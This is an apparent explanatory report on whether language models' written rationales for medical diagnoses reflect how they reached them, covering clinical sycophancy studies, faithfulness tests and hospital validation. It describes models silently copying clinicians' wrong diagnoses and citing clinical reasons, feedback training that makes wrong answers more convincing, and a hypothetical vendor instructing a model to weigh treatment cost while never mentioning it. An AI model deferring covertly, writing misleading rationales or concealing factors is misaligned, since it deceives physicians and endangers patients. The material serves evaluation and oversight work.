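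But suppose that when the model would otherwise have disagreed with the notes, it adopts their diagnosis in a share *e* of cases. Its agreement then multiplies the odds by only

(0.8 + 0.2*e*) ÷ (0.2 + 0.8*e*)

| How often the model gives way to the notes (*e*) | Agreement multiplies the odds by | Chance that the shared diagnosis is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 4 | 6% |
| 25% | 2.1 | 11% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 14% |
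| Always | 1 | 20% |

If the model defers to a physician's opinion half the time, but she assumes its judgment is independent of hers, she will think the risk of a mistake is 6% when it is actually 14%. She might then cancel a scan that she would have ordered had she known the true risk. If the model always defers to her, its agreement is no evidence that she is right.

She could find out by deleting "probable heart attack" and running the notes again, preferably several times. She could also replace it with "probable aortic dissection". If the model then diagnosed dissection and cited the back pain and the difference between his arms, she would know that its earlier agreement was very weak evidence for the first diagnosis. But deleting the line may not be enough, because if the first doctor ordered only heart tests and gave the man aspirin, the rest of the notes still point to a heart attack.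 And when the software reads the record automatically, the physician may not realise that the model was given her colleague's opinion.

### How strongly clinicians' opinions steer a model

The hint test showed that models follow a planted answer without mentioning it, but a hint does not closely resemble a doctor's opinion. Several studies from 2026 replace the hint with something more realistic.

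Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı (2026), in *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, gave five models 200 diagnostic problems in dental radiology, half of which included an image. The models had to name the most likely diagnosis without answer options. In one version, the researchers added a sentence in which a specialist stated that the finding was consistent with a particular wrong diagnosis. Accuracy ranged across models from 53.5% to 65.0% without the sentence and from 28.5% to 44.0% with it. When the specialist's opinion was included, the models rated themselves about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

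The effect was much smaller in the single-message tests in *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2026). Each model answered 308 multiple-choice questions about patients and was told which option a clinician had selected. When the clinician was wrong, Claude Sonnet 5 gave the same wrong answer 5.6% of the time if the clinician was a medical student and 14.9% if the clinician was a specialist. The figures for GPT-4o, a much older model, were 5.9% and 16.7%, so newer models don't necessarily resist better.

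Geduk and colleagues probably found a larger effect because they chose incorrect diagnoses that shared features with the correct one, and because the problems were already hard for the models. They also left the models' extra reasoning modes off. A model that is right 60% of the time should often defer to a specialist, since specialists are usually right. This becomes a problem when the physician reads the model's answer as an independent opinion.

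When a clinician disagrees with a model, the clinician's reasons can affect the model's answer more than their rank does. Zhu, Pan and colleagues let GPT-4o answer first, then told it that it was wrong and that another option was correct. When they gave no reasons, it switched from a right answer to the wrong one 1.2% of the time. When they added a fabricated argument for the wrong option, it switched 31.2% of the time, and 38.7% when the argument also came from someone with professional authority. Good arguments for the right answer corrected 93.5% of its mistakes, so making a model ignore clinicians' reasons would be a bad solution.

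In those conversations, the physician can see the model's answer change. If the physician's opinion is in the notes from the start, she sees only the final answer. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) study this in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*. They tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, running each case 20 times per condition. The models received either the case alone or the case with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps. They were instructed to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician.

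The models used the clinician's list anyway. When an expert's list was present, the share of runs that included at least three of its diagnoses rose from 65.8% to 93.5%. In a separate test with GPT-4o and lists written by real clinicians, the share rose from 8.3% to 79.4%. Some of this is good use of information, and the models included the correct diagnosis more often after seeing the expert's list, by 20.4 percentage points on average. But since the correct diagnosis was on that list, Lopez and colleagues can't say how much of the gain came from better reasoning and how much from copying.

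When the researchers removed the correct diagnosis from the list and replaced the expert's next steps with poor ones, models included the correct diagnosis 5.4 points less often than when they worked alone. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's barely fell. This is a milder test than the case of the man with chest pain, because the researchers removed the correct diagnosis without adding a wrong one.

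Models also repeated the dangerous next steps, which clinicians had rated for potential harm. Of the steps that could cause death, GPT-4o repeated 77.8% at least once in 20 runs, compared with 11.1% for Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting. A step that appears in only one run may be a fluke, and counting only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs reduced the average across all models from 32.1% to 5.3%. Rerunning a model therefore exposes steps that it repeats only occasionally, but GPT-4o still repeated 29.6% of the potentially fatal steps in most of its runs.

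If a model conforms easily, Lopez and colleagues recommend asking for its diagnosis before showing it the clinician's. They also found that adding a sentence in which the clinician admitted uncertainty recovered most of the lost accuracy in the three models they tried.

A model that rarely changes its answer can also reject valid corrections. When a clinician argued for a plausible but wrong diagnosis, the versions of GPT-5 with extra reasoning gave up a right answer only 6% to 7% of the time. But when they were wrong and the clinician was right, they accepted the correction only 26% to 28% of the time. Such a model is more useful for getting a second opinion than for discussing a diagnosis.

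The misleading opinion may also come from the patient. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), models playing the clinician adopted a condition the patient had made up and changed their diagnosis, even when the patient blamed an unrelated organ. If the patient then tells her physician that the AI agrees with her, the physician may not know that the AI got the idea from her.

### More trust in anything that explains itself

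People may also trust a system more simply because it gives an explanation. A physician who does this and hardly looks at how often the system is right treats the explanation as evidence of accuracy.

Studies of whether explanations raise trust have had mixed results:

- *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) added explanations written by a language model to charts about how an AI system worked. Average trust among 128 participants rose from 3.76 to 4.01 out of 5.
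- In *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024), clinicians working on breast cancer didn't trust a system significantly more when it explained more.
- Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez, in *Towards HCXAI*, surveyed 41 health professionals, who ranked clinical validation and algorithmic bias above explainability as influences on their trust.

The survey is weak evidence that explanations have little effect on trust, because what people say influences them can differ from what an experiment would show. Professionals may believe that validation matters most and still respond more strongly to an explanation.

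*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes that almost every type of explanation can affect how much weight clinicians give to an AI system's advice without necessarily helping them tell right advice from wrong. A senior doctor interviewed for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* said, "If it's a plausible explanation, then obviously I would have to rethink". That response is reasonable, since a good doctor should also rethink when someone points out a finding she has missed. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) attributes overreliance partly to mental shortcuts, which people use instead of working through the explanation.

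A hospital could test whether physicians trust a model's answers because of what its rationales say. It could give two groups of physicians the same answers, showing one group the model's real rationales and the other vague rationales that contain nothing checkable. If both groups trusted the answers equally, the content of the rationales would not be the reason for their trust.

Seeing a system make mistakes may not reliably reduce unearned trust in it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), an unhelpful assistant persuaded 56% of the people who disagreed with it in the first round and 35% in the fourth, after they had seen feedback. On a final question, it persuaded 61%. Participants were less sure of their own answers to that question, which may explain why the share rose again. Physicians may be in a similar position, since they are most likely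 to consult a model when they are unsure.

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) found in *Doctors vs. algorithms* that physicians generally trusted an AI system's classification of patients and struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted it. In one of their two experiments, the physicians didn't notice that a treatment was completely ineffective.

### Training that rewards approval

Nobody has to intend to deceive for a model to learn to write convincing rationales for wrong answers. Developers train models partly on the approval of human evaluators, or of other models that imitate them. If evaluators approve a share *r* of right answers and a share *w* of wrong ones, then

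approval rate = P(right) × *r* + P(wrong) × *w*

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and evaluators approve 95% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Its approval rate is 73%. It could raise this to 81% by becoming right about 75% of the time, or by staying as accurate as before and making its wrong answers convincing enough that evaluators approve 60% of them. Training on these approvals rewards both changes equally, and on questions that are too hard for the model, only the second is possible.

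Wen and colleagues showed in 2024 that training a model on human feedback can make it better at convincing people without making it better at its tasks. People had a few minutes to judge each of the model's answers to questions about long texts and each of its solutions to programming problems. After the training, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs. On the questions, the model had learned to select or invent evidence for wrong answers.

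The preference training in *Justified or Just Convincing?* had a similar but weaker effect, and it also helped raters recognise right answers.

A physician who has read hundreds of rationales from an older model may have learned that when she can't find a mistake in one, the answer is usually right. After an update, she may still believe this even though it has become less true. Reading more carefully won't help her discover the change, because the training has favoured the mistakes that readers miss. The developer or hospital has to measure how many wrong answers readers accept before and after each update, using cases with known answers that played no part in the training. Measuring overall accuracy isn't enough, since it can rise while the remaining mistakes become harder to catch.

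### Explanations built to mislead

Someone can also design explanations to hide what a model does. Lakkaraju and Bastani demonstrated this in 2020 with a model for bail decisions that used race and gender, features that users considered unacceptable. Their explanations closely matched the model's decisions but replaced those features with acceptable ones correlated with them. Experts in law and criminal justice who saw these explanations were much more willing to trust the model.

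The method works because features are correlated. Suppose a model refuses bail to everyone in one ethnic group and grants it to everyone else, and a person's postcode correctly indicates whether they belong to that group 95% of the time. An explanation that gives postcode as the rule will then match 95% of the model's decisions, so it will score highly on a test of how well it predicts them.

This is the reverse of Rudin's example, in which an explanation blames race although the model never uses it.

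It is even easier to mislead a reader with a written rationale. A company that sells diagnostic software to an insurer could let the model consider the cost of a patient's treatment but instruct it never to mention cost. When the model advised against a scan, the physician would see only clinical reasons and reasonably conclude that cost had played no part. To check whether it had, an auditor would need to run the model on patients who differed only in their insurance, and ideally read the company's instructions to the model. The company shouldn't choose the test cases, because it could pick ones in which cost makes no difference.

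### Unfaithful rationales and plain mistakes

A model can weigh all of a patient's findings, report accurately how it did so, and still be wrong. The mistake may kill the patient, but the rationale hasn't misled anyone about how the model reached its answer, and it may help the hospital work out what went wrong.

When an unfaithful rationale accompanies a right answer, the harm comes in later cases. Suppose the man with chest pain had been having a heart attack. The model would have copied the first doctor's diagnosis and given the same four reasons, and the man would have received the right treatment. But the physician would have concluded that the model was good at diagnosing chest pain. When the next patient arrived with a dissection and the wrong diagnosis in his notes, she would be more inclined to trust the model if it agreed with that diagnosis.

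Testing the model's accuracy might make this worse. If the notes are right 90% of the time, a model that always copies them will also be right 90% of the time. It will look better than a model that reaches its own diagnosis and is right 80% of the time, even though only the independent model can catch any of the first doctor's mistakes. To tell the two apart, the hospital has to look separately at cases in which the notes were wrong, because the copying model will get none of these right.

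The two kinds of harm can occur together, as in the invented case. The wrong diagnosis endangers the man, and the unfaithful rationale makes the physician less likely to look for the mistake. Correcting the diagnosis would save him but would not make the model's rationales more faithful.

### When a sound argument isn't enough

A good reply to much of this is that if the four reasons are true and support the diagnosis, the physician needn't care where the model got them. Fok and Weld take roughly this view of individual decisions, and for some problems they are clearly right. Someone who can see that a route through a maze doesn't cross a wall doesn't need to know how the system found it.

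The reply works less well when every line of an argument can be true and the conclusion still false. Each of the four reasons does support a heart attack, but the back pain and the difference between the man's arms favour dissection. Any short rationale omits some findings, and the process that produced it affects which ones. If the model weighed all the findings and decided on a heart attack, the ones it omitted probably mattered little to that decision. If it started with the first doctor's diagnosis and looked for support, it may have omitted the findings that count against that diagnosis. A physician who knew which process the model used would have a better idea of how hard to look for contrary evidence.

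The experiment with fabricated arguments shows how easily a model can find such support. Zhu, Pan and colleagues told GPT-4o that a wrong option was correct and asked it to justify the diagnosis, and it did so for all four wrong options in every question. If a model can write a convincing case for any diagnosis it starts from, its case for a heart attack is almost no evidence of one. The physician would have to check the reasons against the patient and compare them with the case for dissection.

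Even a physician who does all that has checked only the argument. She can treat the man based on it, and if she has looked for contrary findings herself, where the four reasons came from no longer matters to his treatment. But she still can't count the model's diagnosis as a second opinion that confirms the first doctor's, because she doesn't know whether the model would have reached it without seeing the notes.

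## Can rationales show that a model is fit for use beyond the cases examined?

A hospital that approves a diagnostic model is predicting how well it will work on future patients. The hospital could base that prediction partly on the reasons the model gave for its diagnoses of earlier patients, if those reasons reveal rules that the model will keep using. Explanations have exposed such rules before, though in the two best-known examples the explanations didn't come from a language model.

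### Asthma and snow

In the mid-1990s, researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, but the researchers judged them too risky to use on patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why. A less accurate model, which had learned readable rules, contained the asthma rule that London discusses. The rule rated asthmatics as low-risk because intensive care had saved so many of them.

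The researchers never saw this rule in the networks, but they assumed the networks had learned it too. They knew several ways to remove it, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women also received unusually aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have treated pregnancy as a sign of low risk.

Caruana and colleagues later went back to the records of 14,199 of these patients with a more accurate kind of readable model. It adds up separate contributions to a patient's risk:

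log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

β₀ sets the baseline risk. Each fⱼ is a curve that shows how one feature, such as age, raises or lowers it, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features. The model has 56 of these terms, and a physician can look at a graph of every one. Asthma again lowered the risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason, and the researchers in the 1990s had missed both. An expert can set a suspect term to zero or redraw its curve, and the model's predictions will change to match.

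In the other example, from *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad image classifier. It learned to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On new photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. The researchers showed ten of its predictions, eight of them correct, to 27 graduate students who had all taken a graduate course in machine learning. They then showed the students the same ten with explanations from LIME, which marked the parts of each photograph that had led to the prediction.

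| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier to work in the real world | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as something it might be using | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

No group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the change, though it seems unlikely to account for most of it.

In the same paper, test accuracy was a bad guide to choosing between two classifiers that sorted messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The first got 94.0% right on new messages from the collection it was trained on, but only 57.3% on web pages from elsewhere. The second, trained after the researchers had removed many of the words that were informative only in that collection, got 88.6% and 69.0%. Someone who compared only the scores on the original collection would have picked the first classifier, which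 did worse on the web pages. People recruited online, who knew a little about religion but had no special knowledge of machine learning, were good at picking the second after seeing explanations for a few messages.

This is a good argument for examining explanations as well as accuracy figures. The worse classifier relied on features like authors' names, and a reader can see that an author's name won't help classify a web page by somebody else.

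### What a language model's prose lacks

The physicians read the pneumonia model itself, so the terms they saw were the ones that produced its predictions. LIME's explanations are only approximations, but they are based on how the classifier responds to changes in the input. When Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on simple models whose important features they already knew, it found more than 90% of those features. The readers also knew enough to recognise a bad rule, since doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous and everyone knows that snow isn't part of a wolf.

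A language model could rely just as heavily on the snow but cite the animal's broad muzzle and pale eyes in its rationale. Models did much the same in the hint tests when they followed a planted answer but cited ordinary clinical findings to support it.

A prose rationale is also incomplete. Caruana and colleagues found the chest pain term without having to suspect it first, because it was on the list of the model's terms. A language model has no such list, and a physician who finds a bad reason in its rationale can't fix the model by deleting that reason from the text.

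Written rationales are also harder to combine across many cases. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that an explanation of one prediction isn't enough to judge a whole model, and that people have time to read only a few explanations. They therefore wrote a program that finds which features matter across all the cases, then picks a small set of cases whose explanations cover as many of those features as possible. People chose between the two classifiers more accurately with these cases than with randomly chosen ones. But the program works only if every explanation is a set of weights on the same list of features. With written rationales, somebody would first have to decide that "hypoxia", "low oxygen" and "saturation of 81%" are the same reason.

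Even a readable model can be too large to present in full. Caruana and colleagues built one to predict, from nearly 4,000 features, which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They examined its predictions for three patients instead of presenting the whole model. Their readers were in a position a little like that of someone sampling a language model's rationales, except that each reason they saw was certain to be one the model had used.

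### Predicting the next answer

The strongest evidence that a language model's own explanations carry over to other cases comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with a similar case. Their test works like this:

1. A model answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a man with chest pain and normal blood pressure has heart disease, and explains its answer.
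2. The researchers take another record from the same dataset that differs in no more than two features, such as age and cholesterol.
3. A second model, the predictor, sees both records and the first model's answer, and predicts how the first model will answer for the new record.
4. The predictor makes the same prediction with the explanation added.

The researchers then compare both predictions with the first model's actual answer. They measure the benefit as the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

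normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose a predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them. Accuracy rose by 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, so the normalised gain is 0.09 ÷ 0.30 = 0.3. A gain of 1 would mean the explanations allowed perfect prediction, and a negative gain would mean they made predictions worse.

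Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases. These came from seven datasets, three of them medical (heart disease, diabetes and the return of breast cancer). The others covered income, employees who leave their jobs, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. Five models acted as predictors, and the researchers averaged their results. Explanations from all 18 models helped, with gains from 11% to 37%. Here are five of them:

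| Model that explained its answers | Predictors' accuracy without explanations | With explanations | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 37% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28% |

The smallest models explained themselves badly, but beyond a modest size, larger models were not clearly better at it. Gemma 3 4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, came first.

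This is evidence in favour of reading rationales. If the models' explanations contained no information about the models, they shouldn't have helped the predictors, unless any sensible explanation would have helped equally. Mayne and colleagues checked that possibility by swapping each explanation for one from another developer's model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, but not by much. For the GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes. For the Gemma 3 models, it was 35.0% and 33.2%.

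Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of their own decisions. The models meet Nisbett and Wilson's standard, which is that a report must beat an outsider's guess. But an outsider's explanation could provide roughly nine-tenths of the gain. One reason may be that, without an explanation, predictors expected a different answer for the second record too often. When the answer had stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time, depending on the predictor, compared with 12% to 20% when they had the explanation. A reasonable account of the first answer might correct that tendency whoever wrote it.

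Some explanations made predictions worse. Between 5% and 15% of them, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, a car could carry straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to carry on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, though anyone who believed its explanation would have predicted that it would carry on again.

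The gain also varied widely across the seven datasets that were averaged. It was 42.8% for diabetes and 6.0% for moral dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B's explanations had a gain of −30.4%. On the breast cancer records, explanations were 1.83 times as likely to mislead every predictor when the two patients differed in whether they had received radiation therapy. Some unpredictability comes from models answering the same question differently on different runs, but this explained less than half of the shortfall in the two models the researchers checked.

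For a hospital, the results are encouraging but limited. The predictors were all models, so a physician might make better or worse use of the same explanations. The two strongest predictors gained only about 5 points of accuracy, against 11 or 12 for the others, because they were already better at predicting without help. The tasks were yes-or-no questions about a short list of features, whereas a physician may have to read several paragraphs of notes and choose from any number of diagnoses. Even with explanations, the predictors were wrong in roughly one case in five.

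The test also covers only cases similar to one that somebody has examined. A hospital that wants to know a model's answer for a slightly older patient can change the age and run the model, which is easier and more reliable than inferring the answer from an explanation. Predicting the answer also doesn't show whether it will be right. Mayne and colleagues warn that an average of this kind may not provide enough assurance when safety depends on the worst cases. The explanations may be most useful for suggesting what to test. If an explanation gives a patient's age as the deciding factor, someone should test the model at other ages.

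### What 100 faultless rationales can rule out

Suppose a hospital's physicians read 100 of a model's rationales and find nothing wrong with any of them. If a share *p* of all its rationales are faulty, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

So the hospital can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 3%, and it can't rule out anything lower. If it uses the model for 20,000 patients a year, that could still mean nearly 600 faulty rationales. Larger samples help, but slowly:

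| Faultless rationales in the sample | Highest fault rate not ruled out | Faults among 20,000 patients at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 590 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 199 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 60 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 20 |

These figures assume that readers notice every fault. In Savage and colleagues' study, two physicians found a mistake in only 65% of the rationales for wrong answers. If readers detect wrong answers at that rate, 100 clean rationales are compatible with an error rate of about 4.5%. If a model relies on a shortcut that its rationales never mention, readers may not detect it however many rationales they read.

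The figures also depend on the sample being drawn at random from the patients the model will advise on. Examples picked by a vendor don't meet this condition, and neither do last year's patients if the hospital has since opened a children's ward. Even a random sample can miss a small group. If one patient in 100 has a wrong diagnosis in the notes, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no such patient.

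A bad rationale is much more informative than a good one. The researchers in the 1990s needed only one rule about asthma to know that something was wrong, but no number of sensible rules would have shown that the rest of the network was safe.

### When the next case is different

A model can do well on one set of cases and badly on another that looks similar. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, changed a single option in multiple-choice questions from MedQA. They replaced the right answer with "None of the other answers" and kept the 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that this was now correct. They asked six models to reason step by step through both versions:

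| Model | Original questions | With "None of the other answers" |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 93% | 84% |
| o3-mini | 96% | 79% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 93% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 49% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 43% |

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasoned through the medicine would do equally well on both versions of the questions, so the drop in scores suggests that models partly match familiar patterns. That inference may be too strong. A model might work out the right treatment, fail to find it among the options, and choose the closest one because exams seldom make "none of the other answers" correct. Scores fell least for the two models trained to reason at length.

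Whichever explanation is right, someone who read the rationales for the original questions would have seen mostly good reasons for mostly right answers, and would have had little cause to expect GPT-4o's accuracy to fall by 37 points. Accuracy on the original questions would have given no better warning, because testing depends on having the right cases just as reading rationales does. The fall is therefore not a reason to prefer testing.

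Newer models have a related weakness. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, removed the right option from multiple-choice questions without replacing it, and told models they could decline to answer. On 250 such questions from MedQA, GPT-5.4 chose a wrong option 64% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 81% of the time. Encouraging models to abstain when unsure reduced the average rate across five models from about 70% to 48%. Similarly, a physician on the ward might ask a model whether the woman with the broken hip has pneumonia or a clot when she has fat embolism. A model that reliably gives good reasons for choosing between two diagnoses may not mention that both are wrong.

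Handler and colleagues also tested models on requests that physicians had written to trick them. One described a five-year-old with strong signs of appendicitis and asked for notes to send the child home with oral antibiotics. Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 3 agreed to the plan, and their responses endorsing it sometimes named appendicitis as the leading diagnosis. A reviewer who had approved the models' diagnostic reasoning would have had no reason to expect this, because the diagnosis was right and the danger was in sending the child home.

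Real patients can differ just as much from the sample. In *ClinEdge*, Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026) collected 32 cases from clinical practice, nearly all with X-rays or other scans. Each had a feature that experts expected to make pattern matching fail, such as an easily missed second fracture. Seven current systems, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, passed 47 of 224 attempts (21%). Their failing answers were fluent and expressed no uncertainty.

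The set is small and deliberately hard, and one of the researchers works for a company that invites AI developers to test their models on the unpublished cases, so the 21% figure can't be applied to ordinary patients. Six cases appeared as both multiple-choice and open questions, with the same patient and images. In 16 of 42 comparisons, a system passed one version and failed the other. Sharma and colleagues ran each version once, so chance may explain some of these differences. Still, if a system that passes a case doesn't reliably pass it in another format, a hospital should be careful about assuming that it will succeed with other patients.

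### Checking a model where it works

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example of validation. Clinicians at 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi could press a button during a consultation to get advice from GPT-4o on diagnosis and treatment. The researchers drew a random sample of these consultations, balanced by age, and a panel of physicians practising in Kenya assessed 1,469 pieces of advice alongside the patients' records.

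The advice agreed wholly or mostly with local guidelines in 99% of cases and contained invented or inaccurate statements in 3.4%. But in 7.8% of cases, the panel considered a recommendation potentially harmful, and a third of those cases raised major concerns. A reviewer who checked only whether the advice followed the guidelines would have missed these problems.

Some of the mistakes depended on where the clinics were. GPT-4o flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, though it is normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. It also interpreted "FGC" in the notes as female genital circumcision, but the clinician meant "fair general condition". A panel in another country, reading the same advice without the notes, might well have missed both mistakes.

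The panel's reading of the model's advice and reasons counted as validation because it used a random sample, the patients' records and a fixed list of questions that every reviewer had to answer. The sample's size also mattered. Major safety concerns arose in 37 of the 1,469 consultations, so a random sample of 100 would have had about an 8% chance of including none. Unsafe doses arose in only six, so a sample of 100 would have missed them all about two-thirds of the time.

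Agweyu and colleagues also found that harmful advice appeared at least partly in the clinician's final notes in 58% of cases, while clinicians acted on only 22% of beneficial advice. They infer that clinicians were much more likely to follow harmful advice. The difference may partly reflect how the harm arose. In most of the major cases, GPT-4o had failed to object to something already in the clinician's notes, so a clinician who kept to her own bad plan would count as having adopted the model's. Even so, nobody could have learned from the rationales alone that clinicians would ignore most of the good advice.

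An audit like this can't show whether patients do better, because it has no comparison group. A later randomised trial in 16 Kenyan clinics, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without a language model's help and followed 9,691 patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the model and 2.0% without it. After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial didn't establish a benefit. It found no sign that the model was unsafe. The University of Birmingham said in a statement on the trial that the tool had improved the quality of clinicians' decisions. This reported improvement didn't lead to a measurable difference in how patients fared over the two weeks, perhaps because treatment rarely failed in either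 group.

### Why experience isn't enough

Audits and trials are expensive, so a hospital might hope that its physicians would notice a bad model by using it. Vinas and colleagues tested this with 223 physicians in two experiments. Each physician treated 60 imaginary patients with a rare disease. An AI system had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug worked no better in one group than in the other.

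| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
| Got the drug, if labelled highly sensitive | 89% | 78% |
| Got the drug, if labelled low | 56% | 37% |
| Drug's true effectiveness, out of 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Physicians' rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Physicians' rating for "low" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |

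In the first experiment, the labels looked right because the physicians gave the drug to more of the "highly sensitive" patients. As a result, about 65% of patients with that label would have recovered, compared with 48% of the others. Asthmatics with pneumonia had likewise appeared to be at low risk because of the treatment they received. To avoid being misled, a physician had to compare only the patients who had received the drug, and 70% of those recovered whatever their label.

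In the second experiment, which had no such trap, the same share of patients recovered in every group, with or without the drug. The physicians still rated the drug as moderately effective and the labels as informative.

The disease was fictitious, so the physicians had no prior knowledge of it, and nobody told them whether the AI system had been tested. They may reasonably have assumed that it had, and Vinas and colleagues accept that following the labels could have been sensible at first. The system gave no reasons, so the experiments can't show whether a rationale would have made the physicians more or less willing to doubt the system. On a real ward, they would know more about the disease, but they would see fewer similar patients, wait longer for the outcomes and often never learn them.

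Anyone who kept count could easily have found evidence that the drug was useless. The 118 physicians in the second experiment gave it to roughly 4,100 of their 7,080 patients, and a table of recovery rates would have shown about 70% in every cell. But no physician saw such a table, because each saw only 60 patients, one at a time, and every patient came with a label.

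## What makes a rationale easier to check?

Clearer writing doesn't seem to be enough to make a rationale easier to check. Zhu and colleagues had a small model, Tulu 3.1, rewrite its own rationales and those of other models in three styles: numbered steps, formal prose, and a shorter version without repetition. They scored how well the rationales let readers tell right answers from wrong ones. On grade-school arithmetic, every style lowered the score for all three models that had answered the questions. On the other tests, the effects were small and inconsistent.

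They also tried making rationales sound less sure by ranking the answers by the model's confidence and rewording the least confident ones to express doubt. Rewording either all of the answers or none usually worked best, and the gain was typically below 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models' confidence was a poor guide to which answers were wrong, so the hedging didn't help raters find them.

### Adding information from outside the rationale

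Two other methods did raise the score, and both brought in information that the original rationale didn't contain. The first compares several of the model's own solutions:

1. The model answers the same question several more times.
2. Tulu reads the main rationale beside the alternatives and notes where they disagree and which steps look doubtful.
3. Tulu rewrites the main rationale to include those doubts, but keeps its final answer.

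The second method checks facts. Tulu splits the rationale into separate claims, and a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, labels each one correct, incorrect or impossible to verify. Tulu then adds a visible note after every claim that didn't pass.

This is how often raters caught Tulu's own wrong answers after first accepting them:

| Test | Original rationale | After comparing solutions | After the fact-check |
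|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school arithmetic | 42% | 61% | not tried |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 40% | 42% | 59% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 42% | 20% | 47% |

Comparing solutions helps catch arithmetic errors because a slip in one solution often won't recur in the next. But TruthfulQA consists of questions that models tend to answer confidently and wrongly. If every solution to one of them repeats the same misconception, comparing the solutions won't reveal it, and the rewritten rationale may look more reliable than the original.

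The same could happen with the woman with the broken hip. If four solutions list fat embolism as the diagnosis and a fifth lists a clot because the patient missed doses of her blood thinner, the physician learns that she should check whether the patient missed those doses. But if all five solutions copied "fat embolism" from a referral letter, their agreement is not additional evidence for that diagnosis.

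The fact-checking result may not carry over to hospitals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was far more capable than the small models it checked, and a hospital that already uses the best available model can't buy a better one to check it. The raters were also models, and none of the tests was specifically medical, so it's unclear how much the notes would help a physician.

### Tying each claim to the patient's record

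A physician can check a claim about a patient faster if the rationale shows her where it came from. Li, Burre and colleagues (2026), in *EVIGEN*, describe a system that does this for records too long for anyone to read in full. It predicts, for example, whether a patient will die within a year of leaving hospital, and works in three stages:

1. A trained search program finds the passages that best predict the outcome. It estimates how much each one raised or lowered the predicted risk.
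2. A language model writes a rationale with five factors. Each has an exact quotation, a reference to the source note, a sentence or two of reasoning and the passage's score. A simple text search confirms that the quotation is in the note.
3. A second language model checks each step and flags the doubtful ones.

Li and colleagues counted a rationale as "faithful" only if it passed 22 checks of whether its quotations were real and its reasoning followed from them. Of GPT-4o-mini's mortality rationales, 23% passed when it worked from the full record and 65% passed when it worked from the selected passages.

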